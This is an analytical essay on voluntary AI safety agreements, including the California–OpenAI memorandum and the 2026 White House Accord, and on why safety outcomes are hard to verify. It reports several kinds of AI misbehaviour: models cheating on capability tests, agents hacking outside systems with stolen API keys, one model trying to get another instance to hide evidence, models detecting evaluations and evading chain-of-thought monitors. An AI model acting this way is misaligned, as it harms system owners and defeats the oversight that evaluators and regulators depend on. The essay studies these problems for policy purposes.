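# Governance terms and outcome terms in voluntary AI safety commitments

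## Three kinds of terms in a safety commitment

Since 2023, companies that develop advanced AI systems have signed a series of safety agreements with governments. Most of the promises in these agreements concern how a company organises and checks its own work, and few concern what its systems will or will not do. Promises of the first kind are easier to verify. A company can show that it appointed a board safety committee by producing the resolution, the date and the members' names. If it promised that its model would cause no serious harm, it can prove very little, because a year without a known disaster may be due to luck, the model may have caused harm that nobody traced back to it, and harm could still occur later.

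A voluntary commitment is a safety promise that no law requires a company to make, although the law may attach consequences once the company has made it. The counterparty is the body that receives the promise. Some counterparties have little influence over the company beyond publicity and goodwill. Others are regulators, public bodies with the legal power to sue the company, fine it or withhold an approval it needs. American state attorneys general count as regulators in this sense. The California Attorney General (2025), in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, cites the office's primary responsibility under state law for supervising charitable trusts. OpenAI is headed by a nonprofit that holds charitable assets in California.

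The main agreements are these:

- **July 2023:** the White House voluntary AI commitments, which the Biden administration secured from seven companies at first and from others later that year.
- **May 2024:** the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made around a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea hosted.
- **July 2025:** the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.
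- **27 October 2025:** the California memorandum, between OpenAI and the state's attorney general, on the restructuring of the company.
- **29 September 2026:** the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), between the US president and the leaders of six companies.

The six companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Super intelligence" in the title is the Trump administration's new official name for AI.

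### Governance, process and outcome

A governance term is a clause about who makes decisions and who oversees. It might create a board committee, define what the committee may order, or set how many directors must be independent of management.

A process term commits the company to an activity, such as testing, monitoring, auditing, reporting or giving a government tester access to its models. According to EY, several leading developers agreed in May 2026 to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US Commerce Department, access to new models before release.

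An outcome term promises a result, such as no unauthorised access to outside systems or an incident rate below a stated level. Under a threshold pledge, a company promises to stop or to add safeguards once a model's measured capability or risk reaches a stated level. This is a hybrid, because a measurement triggers the pledge but the company promises an action.

### A test for sorting clauses

The wording of a clause does not always reveal which kind it is, or what it would be worth in a dispute. Four questions help:

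- What fact would show a breach?
- Who holds the evidence of that fact?
- When would the evidence appear?
- Could an outsider, such as a judge or an auditor, confirm it?

The table applies these three kinds of terms to six clauses, four from the California memorandum and two from the Accord. The Accord's wording comes from The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), a partisan outlet's report that reproduces the operative clauses at length. The Safety and Security Committee, part of OpenAI's nonprofit board, can require safety measures and halt releases.

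| Clause | Kind | Fact that would show a breach | Who holds the evidence | When it appears | Could an outsider confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board and not on the for-profit company's (memorandum) | Governance | The chair's name among the for-profit's directors | OpenAI, in its corporate records | At once | Yes |
| The committee has authority to require safety measures, up to halting a release (memorandum) | Governance | A resolution that removes the power, or a release against the committee's order | OpenAI, in its board papers | At once for a resolution; otherwise only in a conflict | Yes, with access to the papers |
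| The nonprofit gives the attorney general 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control (memorandum) | Process | Consent without a notice 21 days earlier | The attorney general as well as OpenAI | When news of the transaction reaches the attorney general | Yes |
| OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" (memorandum) | Process | A complete end to all such measures | OpenAI | Perhaps never | Hardly |
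| The company works with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (Accord) | Process | No auditor at work | The company | When someone asks for the auditor's name | Yes for the auditor's existence, much less for the quality of the audit |
| The company has internal controls "to ensure that its models do not hack" (Accord) | Mixed | No controls or, on a stricter reading, one break-in | The company and, after a break-in, the victim | On inspection, or when someone notices the break-in | In part |

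The governance clauses do well on all four questions, but an outsider checking them would confirm only that certain powers exist. OpenAI agreed that the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI did not promise that the committee will use this power, so the committee could approve every release for ten years without breaching the clause.

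The notice clause is probably the easiest of the six to check, because the counterparty, the attorney general's office, has half of the evidence: it knows whether a letter arrived. Similarly, under the agreements on access before release, government testers would know if they had not received a model.

A process term can also require very little, as the clause on teenagers shows. OpenAI promised only to go on taking measures, though the clause sounds like a promise that teenagers will be safer. It lists no measures and gives no baseline or number, so one modest safeguard would arguably satisfy it. Process terms are generally easier to check than outcome terms, but that depends on the drafting, because a vague activity can be as hard to litigate as a vague result.

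The auditor clause has a milder form of the same weakness. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. An outsider could therefore learn that a company had hired an evaluator but have no standard for judging how much the evaluator examined. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This criticism of one text does not mean that process terms must be loose. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier models can be written so that outsiders can verify and independently audit them. Both positions could well be right, since Wheeler describes what the six companies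 signed and Martin and Kelly describe what a fuller agreement could contain.

### A process with an outcome as its aim

A law firm summary and a news report interpret the Accord's clause on hacking differently. Under the clause, each company should implement robust internal controls to monitor its models "and to ensure" that they do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The law firm summary, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), treats this as a promise of controls whose purpose is to prevent hacking. Mascellino's news report treats the same words as adding a separate duty to ensure that the models do not hack.

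The two readings describe different promises. Suppose a model breaks into a hospital's network. On Crowell & Moring's reading, the company can answer that it had robust controls and they failed, and the dispute is then about whether the controls were robust. On Mascellino's reading, the break-in is itself the breach. The grammar favours Crowell & Moring's reading, because the company promises to implement controls and the words about hacking state the aim of those controls. The word "unintended" weakens the clause further, because the company is the best source of evidence about what it intended.

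Even so, this outcome is easier to establish than "no serious harm" would be. Developers do hold much of the evidence. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents of their own. But the victim of a break-in also has logs, so a developer cannot count on being the only one who knows about it. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) cites the best-known case, from July 2026, in which a large number of AI agents accessed Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without permission.

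The verbs in a commitment matter too. Connor Martin used to negotiate agreements with companies as deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he points out that the signatories of the Accord only "believe" that each company "should" implement the controls. He considers both words unfalsifiable and says that any government lawyer would strike them from a CFIUS agreement. On this view, no fact would show a breach of the hacking clause, however one reads the rest of it. However, The Western Journal's report also contains a later sentence in which the companies describe themselves as "committed to doing this". That gives a critic slightly stronger grounds for alleging a breach, though "this"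 refers to implementing controls and audits.

### Observable and verifiable

The questions about who holds the evidence and whether an outsider could confirm it correspond to the distinction in contract economics between observable and verifiable facts. A fact is observable if the parties to the contract can see it, and verifiable if one of them can prove it to an outsider such as a court.

Suppose a restaurant owner hires an experienced cook and wants the cook to train the junior staff well. The owner is in the kitchen most evenings, so after a month both of them know whether the cook explains things patiently or mostly shouts. The quality of the training is therefore observable. But if the owner withholds a bonus because the training is poor, and the cook sues, the judge has little to go on except their conflicting accounts. Anticipating this, they agree in writing that the cook will work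 five shifts a week, hold a food hygiene certificate and give each junior a two-hour lesson on Mondays. A judge can check these terms by looking at a rota, the certificate and a signed lesson sheet. The Monday lesson is a process term. None of the three terms is the outcome the owner wanted most, which is well-trained juniors.

The counterparty to an AI commitment usually cannot watch the company's work. The company alone may know what a model did during an internal test, in which case the fact is not observable in the sense above, let alone verifiable. Process terms are useful partly because they can change this. Under the California memorandum, for example, senior people from OpenAI's for-profit company make themselves available to the attorney general's office every quarter, and OpenAI undertakes to supply timely information about its operations. Such meetings can make a fact observable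 to the office. An independent auditor's report can go further and provide proof that a third party might accept. Neither works automatically, since a company can be selective in a meeting and an auditor can only report on what it had access to.

Verifiability also depends on how much time and money it takes to check a term. A court with expert witnesses and enough time could form a view on the cook's teaching, and perhaps on the robustness of a company's controls. The parties have to judge in advance whether anyone would go to that expense. In some fields the legislature has made this judgement for them. Connor Martin explains that the agreements he negotiated at CFIUS must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. He finds that the Accord leaves others to create those conditions.

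### Two meanings of "voluntary"

People who call a commitment voluntary may mean that no law required the company to sign it, or that nobody can enforce it in court. The two often go together, so they are easy to confuse.

The Accord is voluntary in both senses. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that several executives, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and AMD's Lisa Su, came to the White House meeting and left without signing, which is fair evidence that signing was optional. The same article describes the agreement as not legally enforceable, and Baker Botts find no formal enforcement mechanism in it. In The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, House Speaker Mike Johnson calls the Accord voluntary and President Trump calls it "morally" binding. These descriptions are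 compatible, since a promise can bind morally without giving anyone a right to sue.

The California memorandum is voluntary only in the sense that OpenAI chose to enter it. No statute obliged OpenAI to promise that the chair of a safety committee would stay off a particular board. By signing, OpenAI agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco would resolve disputes under the memorandum and that neither side could end the arrangement without the other's written consent. The choice to sign was not entirely free, because the attorney general agreed in return, on certain conditions, not to object to a restructuring that OpenAI wanted.

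There are intermediate cases. A developer can decline to sign the EU code, but the AI Act still applies to it. A company that breaks a promise with no enforcement clause can still draw a regulator's attention, for instance under laws against deceptive business practices.

The California memorandum has 28 numbered paragraphs and can be enforced in court. On safety, OpenAI promised a committee, an independent chair, a power to halt releases and continued "measures", but no safety result. This suggests that a counterparty that can go to court does not necessarily insist on results, though the evidence comes from only one negotiation.

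## Why safety outcomes are hard to verify

A developer that promised a safety result for the harms that worry governments most would have to show that a rare event did not happen, or happened less often than an agreed rate. Part of the difficulty is statistical and would remain even if the developer were honest and an auditor could see everything.

### Rare events in testing

Suppose a company promises that its model will break into an outside system in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs, where a run is one attempt at one task. If the true rate is p per run, the chance that an auditor sees no break-ins in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants that chance to be at most 5%, so that a model at or above the limit would rarely pass. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n of roughly 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 runs without a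 break-in. If one break-in occurs, the auditor needs about 474,000 runs to support the same claim.

A developer could probably afford 300,000 short automated runs, though tasks that take a model hours would cost far more. It is harder to ensure that the runs are clean, independent and representative.

A run counts as clean only if the auditor would have noticed a break-in. If the monitoring catches half of all break-ins, the auditor needs 600,000 runs without an alarm.

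Test runs are not independent when the auditor repeats a small number of tasks. Running a thousand tasks 300 times each reveals less than running 300,000 different tasks, because a model that handles a task safely once will probably do so again. Failures can also cluster strongly. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three small language models school maths problems and varied the names and numbers. On one problem, about 82% of one model's failures involved a single value, the fraction 2/7. A test set without 2/7 would have made that model look far more reliable than it was.

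Test runs are representative if they resemble the model's actual use. But nobody knows in advance everything users will ask of a new model, and attackers deliberately look for unusual inputs.

Clustering can also reduce the number of test runs needed. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million runs with ordinary random sampling. (This exceeds 300,000 because measuring a rate precisely takes more data than showing that it is below a limit.) They instead learn which inputs tend to cause failures, sample those more heavily and correct for the uneven sampling. In the best case, this cut the number of runs by a factor of 156. But they knew the full range of possible inputs, and they left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to measure. The method might suit a narrow promise about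 a well-defined type of request, but it would help much less with a promise about everything an AI agent might do on the internet.

Developers' own tests are large, but not on this scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence of an improvement, but it would be weak proof of a low absolute rate, since even 54,000 clean runs would show only that the rate was below about 1 in 18,000. OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

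### Rare events in a company's record

Nobody can run 300,000 trials of a real disaster, so a counterparty might have to judge a company by its record. Suppose a careful company has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in any year and a careless one has a 4% chance. These figures are invented, but any government would care about a twofold difference in risk.

A year without a disaster is about 1.02 times as likely if the company is careful (0.98) as if it is careless (0.96). A counterparty that began 50% confident that the company is careful would be 50.5% confident after one such year and about 55% confident after ten. To reach 95% confidence, it would need a likelihood ratio of 20, which would take about 145 disaster-free years, because (0.98/0.96)^145 ≈ 20.

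Pooling evidence from several companies shortens the wait. The six signatories of the Accord produce six company-years of evidence every year, so they would reach 145 company-years in about 24 years. But the result would apply to the group as a whole, and no one could use it to identify a careless member. The companies would also have replaced their models and methods many times by then.

A disaster would not show for certain whether a company was careful or careless either. It is twice as likely at the careless company, so it shifts the odds by a factor of only two. Over ten years, the careful company has an 18% chance of at least one disaster, while the careless company has a 66% chance of none. If both had promised "no disaster", enforcing the promise would quite often penalise the careful company instead of the careless one.

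A counterparty therefore has reason to look at precautions directly, for example by asking whether a company tests its models before release and who can stop a launch. But it then has to assume that the precautions reduce the risk, and the rarity of disasters makes this assumption hard to check, just as it makes outcomes hard to verify.

### A measurement that depends on the scoring

The parties could avoid the problem of rare events by limiting something testers can measure now, such as a model's capabilities. Capabilities are not safety outcomes, but a clause about them would at least contain a number, though that number may be unstable.

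In June 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

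Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR normally scores cheating as failure, but it also calculated what would happen under other rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
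| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If a contract had capped the time horizon at 24 hours, the company could have cited the first row to claim compliance, and a critic could have cited the second to dispute it. METR also believes the prompts and exact wording of the task instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so two honest testers might get different results from the same tasks.

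The parties could settle most arguments about compliance by agreeing on a scoring rule in advance, though the agreed number might still describe the model poorly. METR did conclude that Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, but it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This seems a reasonable expert judgement. Threshold pledges often depend on such judgements, which a court would find harder to review than a single figure.

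### Tests that models recognise

A test result predicts a model's later behaviour only if the model behaves similarly in tests and in real use. Models are getting better at telling these settings apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each of the three closed-source families, the newest model scored highest. Because the models were asked directly, the study does not show how often they notice a test unprompted or act on it.

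The evidence on behaviour is more mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested language models that control robots and examined their written reasoning during hazardous tasks. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of the others. If the suspicion caused the difference, simulated tests will understate how often such models act unsafely in real use. But the two groups of episodes could differ in other ways, and *SayDo* finds no systematic influence of test awareness on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, but it still carried out the instruction.

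The possibility that a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested can be enough to stop an assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model. The model remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. If a safety promise had depended on that assessment, nobody could have said whether the company had kept it.

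### Tracing harm, and who holds the evidence

To count a real-world harm, someone must first trace it to a particular model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes how a group of independent researchers, the Nightingale collective, searched the web for traces of agents that had taken unauthorised actions. One researcher found that agents had collected other people's exposed API keys, which are passcodes that let software use a service, and had used them to pull data from an FBI crime statistics site. The requests presumably looked to the site's operator as if they came from the keys' owners. Agents also made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built. Even after this search, Nolan writes only that OpenAI "seemingly" built the agents.

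Harm is even harder to attribute to a model when a person uses the model to cause it. A fraudster who drafts letters with a chatbot might have succeeded without it, or might have used chatbots from two companies. To show that one model caused the victim's loss, a claimant would have to establish what would have happened without that model. A promise of "no serious harm" would need a rule for such cases as well as a definition of harm.

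The developer often holds the records that could show whether a safety outcome was achieved. For example, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws on OpenAI's own investigation of the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that after the Nightingale researchers found agents using a German wiki to share tips on cheating in OpenAI's evaluations, OpenAI acknowledged the incident but did not say when it had learned of it. OpenAI also argued that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing unintended behaviour. That may be true, but without a standard, companies have considerable freedom over which incidents to disclose and when.

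An outside evaluator helps, but depends on the company for access. METR published its report on Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve the text. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and says its conclusions did not change as a result. It also says that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. According to METR, an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are merely learning to evade the company's monitoring, because that would require deep access to internal systems.

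The company's own knowledge also has gaps. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Astra also sometimes evaded its monitors in tests where OpenAI told it to. The test conditions were artificial, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely overall to violate safety restrictions. Still, the results suggest that some incidents could go unseen by either party, leaving the outcome unobservable.

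### Why a cap on incidents penalises detection

Some safety outcomes are verifiable. Unauthorised intrusions are distinct enough to be counted, and they often show up in the victim's logs. A company could promise, for example, that its models will make no more than ten a year.

The parties to a cap on intrusions can count only the intrusions that someone detects, and the company does much of the detecting. Suppose its models make 40 intrusions in the first year and its monitoring catches 20% of them. The company reports eight and has kept its promise. It then improves both its models and its monitoring, so in the second year there are only 20 intrusions, of which it catches 80%. It now reports 16 and has broken its promise, although the true number has halved. A company under such a cap can save money and avoid embarrassment by monitoring less.

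A cap on incidents would reward a company for recording fewer of them, whether its models had behaved better or had only hidden their misbehaviour. METR's comments on Sol show why this would be a bad incentive. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents in which the model misbehaved, including attempts to have another instance of the model conceal evidence. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported them, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it.

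Astra's lower number of flags is similarly hard to interpret. The obvious explanation is better behaviour, which OpenAI's other alignment tests support. But monitors that read the chain of thought may also flag a model less often if it reveals less there, and the two effects can't be told apart from the number of flags.

A company has less reason to avoid looking for intrusions if it knows that victims or independent researchers may find them. But the Nightingale researchers found what agents had left on public pages, and they would have much more trouble finding intrusions that leave no public trace. A drafter could also set no cap on the number of intrusions and make it a breach to conceal one or report it late. This would give the company a reason to look, or at least no reason to avoid looking, but it would be a process term.

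A cap would work better if an outside party did the counting and used the same method for every company. At least one industry has made a voluntary commitment under roughly those conditions.

### The European carmakers' promise of 1998

In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) made a commitment to the European Commission that new cars sold in the European Union would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. The ICCT, a clean transport research organisation, describes this as a 25% cut from the 1995 level and reports that the Japanese and Korean manufacturers' associations agreed to similar terms.

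The carmakers' emissions target was an outcome term, so they could choose how to reach it, whether with better engines, lighter cars or more diesels. They could promise this because a standard test already existed. When the European Commission assessed the agreement, it noted that the target was clearly quantified and that the parties would measure emissions by the procedure in an existing EU directive.

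Other features made the promise easier to verify than a promise about AI incidents. Every petrol or diesel car emits carbon dioxide, so nobody had to wait for a rare event. Countries register new cars, which gave the parties a denominator. Member states supplied the monitoring data, so the Commission did not have to rely on the industry's own figures. AI developers and governments have not agreed on a definition of an incident, whereas car emissions are measured in grams per kilometre. They also have no official count of model runs comparable to the register of new cars.

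ACEA's carmakers clearly missed their target. According to the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010), the average for their cars fell from 170.4 grams per kilometre in 2000 to 153.3 grams in 2008, which was still 13.3 grams, or nearly 10%, above the target. Two problems with the measurements were too small to plausibly explain the gap. The test procedure had changed after the carmakers made their promise, but the Commission's correction for this in earlier reports lowered the figures by only 0.7%, or about one gram. Bulgaria submitted no data for 2008, but it was one small market among 27.

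A verifiable promise can therefore still fail. The carmakers had promised a joint average, and the ICCT points to the lack of a binding share of the cut for each manufacturer. Yearly reductions between 1998 and 2006 were only 0.6% to 2.2%. An AI agreement that limited the total number of incidents across all signatories would have a similar weakness.

The measurement did provide early, public evidence that the industry was falling behind. The campaign group Transport & Environment argues in *How Clean are Europe’s Cars?* (2009) that the failure was already quite clear by 2006 and that it inspired the binding targets that followed. In milder terms, the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) record that in February 2007 the Commission saw progress towards 140 grams but concluded that the EU would miss its further objective of 120 grams by 2012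 without additional measures.

The regulation set a binding average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre. According to Zemo Partnership's *European regulations for new car CO2 emissions enter into force*, this limit was phased in between 2012 and 2015. Emissions began to fall faster before it applied. The average for all new cars dropped by 3.3% in 2008, the largest relative fall since monitoring began. Transport & Environment attributes the fuel-saving models introduced that year partly to the approaching law, but also to record oil prices and new emissions-based taxes. The Commission adds that the economic crisis may have contributed.

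## Why both sides accept governance terms

European carmakers could promise a result in 1998 because an official test already measured it. AI developers and governments have no comparable test for most harms, which is one reason their agreements contain mainly governance and process terms. Three other explanations are plausible: the limits of the counterparty's legal powers, the burden a promise places on each side, and competition law. Several explanations may apply to the same agreement, but they predict outcome terms under different conditions.

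| Explanation | When the parties should agree on an outcome term |
|---|---|
| Verifiability | When someone other than the company can measure the result cheaply |
| Jurisdiction | When the counterparty's powers cover the result itself, and not only the company's organisation |
| Cost | When the company can estimate what a failure would cost and receives something worth more in return |
| Competition law | When each company promises alone, or when the law lets rivals promise together |

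### Verifiability

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which it applies. Technology-based rules tell a firm what equipment or methods to use. Performance-based rules set a result and leave the method to the firm. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage and require the firm to identify its hazards, choose its own controls and check whether the controls work.

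In their view, a performance standard is workable if the government can measure the result cheaply, and the government can prescribe a technology if firms are alike and their technology is stable. If neither condition holds, the case for management-based regulation is strong, because firms know far more about their own hazards than the government could cheaply find out.

Food safety is one example. American meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to detect microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A meat plant must list the hazards at each stage of processing, find the points where it can remove or reduce them, and set a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It must check that it stays within the limits, keep records, and correct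 any failures.

AI seems to meet both conditions. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that the technology is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules or uniform performance tests. For instance, a ban on using race as a variable would not stop a model from discriminating if it could infer race from postcodes. They make an exception for narrow uses, because an AI-assisted car brake could undergo the same test as any other brake. A general-purpose model has too many uses for a single such test.

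This theory explains process terms better than governance terms. A meat plant can follow its HACCP plan regardless of who sits on its board. The theory explains why agreements specify board committees only with the added premise that a committee's existence is even easier to verify than a plan's quality.

The theory also concerns rules that a government can enforce. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms will probably not carry out costly plans in the public interest unless the regulator can ensure that they do. Under HACCP, federal inspectors can read the plan and all related records, take their own samples and find a plant in violation if it ships contaminated food. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals is much weaker. Firms that use large quantities must plan how to use less, and a state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but the firms need not follow it and the public cannot see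 it. A voluntary AI commitment without inspections is weaker still, because even the planning is optional.

### Jurisdiction

A public body tends to ask for what its powers cover. The board terms in the California memorandum fit this explanation, since the attorney general negotiated them as a supervisor of charities. Similarly, according to Crowell & Moring, an advisory committee recommended in 2025 that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects investors largely through disclosure, require companies to disclose how their boards oversee the use of AI.

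However, bodies with different powers often ask for similar things. After a chemical leak killed more than 2,000 people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, two American agencies wrote rules on chemical accidents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wanted to protect workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted to protect the wider public. As Coglianese and Lazer describe, both required firms to analyse hazards and plan controls, and the rules overlapped so much that a firm could satisfy both with one management system. The agencies' different jurisdictions did not lead them to different kinds of rules. This is imperfect evidence, because OSHA was following an instruction from Congress to require management practices.

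Jurisdiction does not explain the Accord as easily. A president has much broader responsibilities than a charity supervisor, yet the Accord also calls for a board committee. Jurisdiction may therefore explain why California's terms cover OpenAI's nonprofit in such detail, but it cannot explain the general preference for governance terms.

### Cost

A company can estimate what a safety committee will cost in fees, staff time and delays. It also controls whether it complies, since no user or attacker can abolish the committee. The cost of an outcome term is much harder to estimate. If a company agreed to pay $1 billion if its models caused a disaster, the promise would cost an average of $20 million a year with a 2% annual chance of disaster, and $40 million with a 4% chance. The company might not know which figure was right, because disasters are too rare for it to learn its own risk from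 experience.

Governance terms are even easier to accept if the company already does what they require. Crowell & Moring note that many AI developers already have internal safety teams. The newsletter article *Incumbent Advantage* goes further and claims that every signatory of the Accord already had all four of its layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. If so, signing required little change from the companies.

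Governance terms also save officials time and effort. Officials can announce a commitment without waiting for Congress to pass a law, and they don't need engineers to check that a committee exists. The six companies signed the Accord 17 days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace of AI development. The text is a single page, and it says only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time". Congress is still considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the same principles, according to Crowell & Moring.

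*Incumbent Advantage* suggests a further benefit for the companies. If Congress later makes the four layers compulsory, the signatories will already comply, while smaller developers will have to build the same structures from scratch. This could happen, but the argument rests on who would gain, which does not establish what the signatories intended.

The explanation that governance terms demand little of companies is weak because it would fit almost any undemanding agreement. The California memorandum is a better test because a power to halt releases could be a heavy burden on OpenAI. OpenAI accepted it in return for the attorney general's promise not to object to the restructuring, which suggests that companies will accept demanding terms if the counterparty has enough to offer. But the attorney general still obtained a power rather than an outcome, so a light burden on the company can't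 be the whole explanation.

### Competition law

Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September 2026. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI (the developer of Grok, called xAI in reports on the Accord) and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. As Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that this would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

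The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that joint promises to slow down raise serious issues under the Act, because a plaintiff can describe them as agreements between rivals to restrict output or slow innovation. A statute on cooperative research gives only partial protection.

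The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). On their theory, a threshold pledge could be lawful if one company made it independently but unlawful if four rivals agreed on it.

Lawyers and officials disagree about whether safety cooperation needs special protection. Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal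 Trade Commission, called the bid "moat-digging". He suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would protect established companies from competitors. He also doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for both, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

Others think existing law is flexible enough. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any AI laboratory with a specific concern. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

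These positions partly concern different activities. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq considers this a useful model for sharing information about vulnerabilities, but cautions that it does not necessarily cover agreements on development pace or release timing. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether a coordinated slowdown should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

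Competition law is a good explanation for the lack of joint promises about pace, but a poor one for the lack of a limit on incidents. A promise of no more than ten break-ins a year does not directly restrict what a company sells, and each company could make it separately. Competition law also cannot explain why the California memorandum contains no safety result, since the memorandum involves no competitor of OpenAI. The carmakers' joint target also shows that rivals can sometimes promise an outcome together, at least in Europe and to a public authority.

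Process terms can raise antitrust problems too. The Accord's signatories are to "meet regularly to establish standards", and Crowell & Moring think this may cause concern. A promise by each company to set up its own board committee is probably safer, because the companies don't have to agree on anything about their products.

### A model with two tasks

Each of these explanations gives the parties a reason to choose governance terms, but none implies that the terms make AI safer. A standard problem in economics is whether to reward what one can measure when something else matters more. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a principal who wants an agent to do several things but cannot measure all of them.

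Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples include teachers and builders. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, the teachers may drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Homeowners seldom pay a builder extra for finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant. A builder who worked for such a bonus might rush and take less care over details. Commercial buyers offer such bonuses more often, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to the buyers' greater ability to specify and monitor quality.

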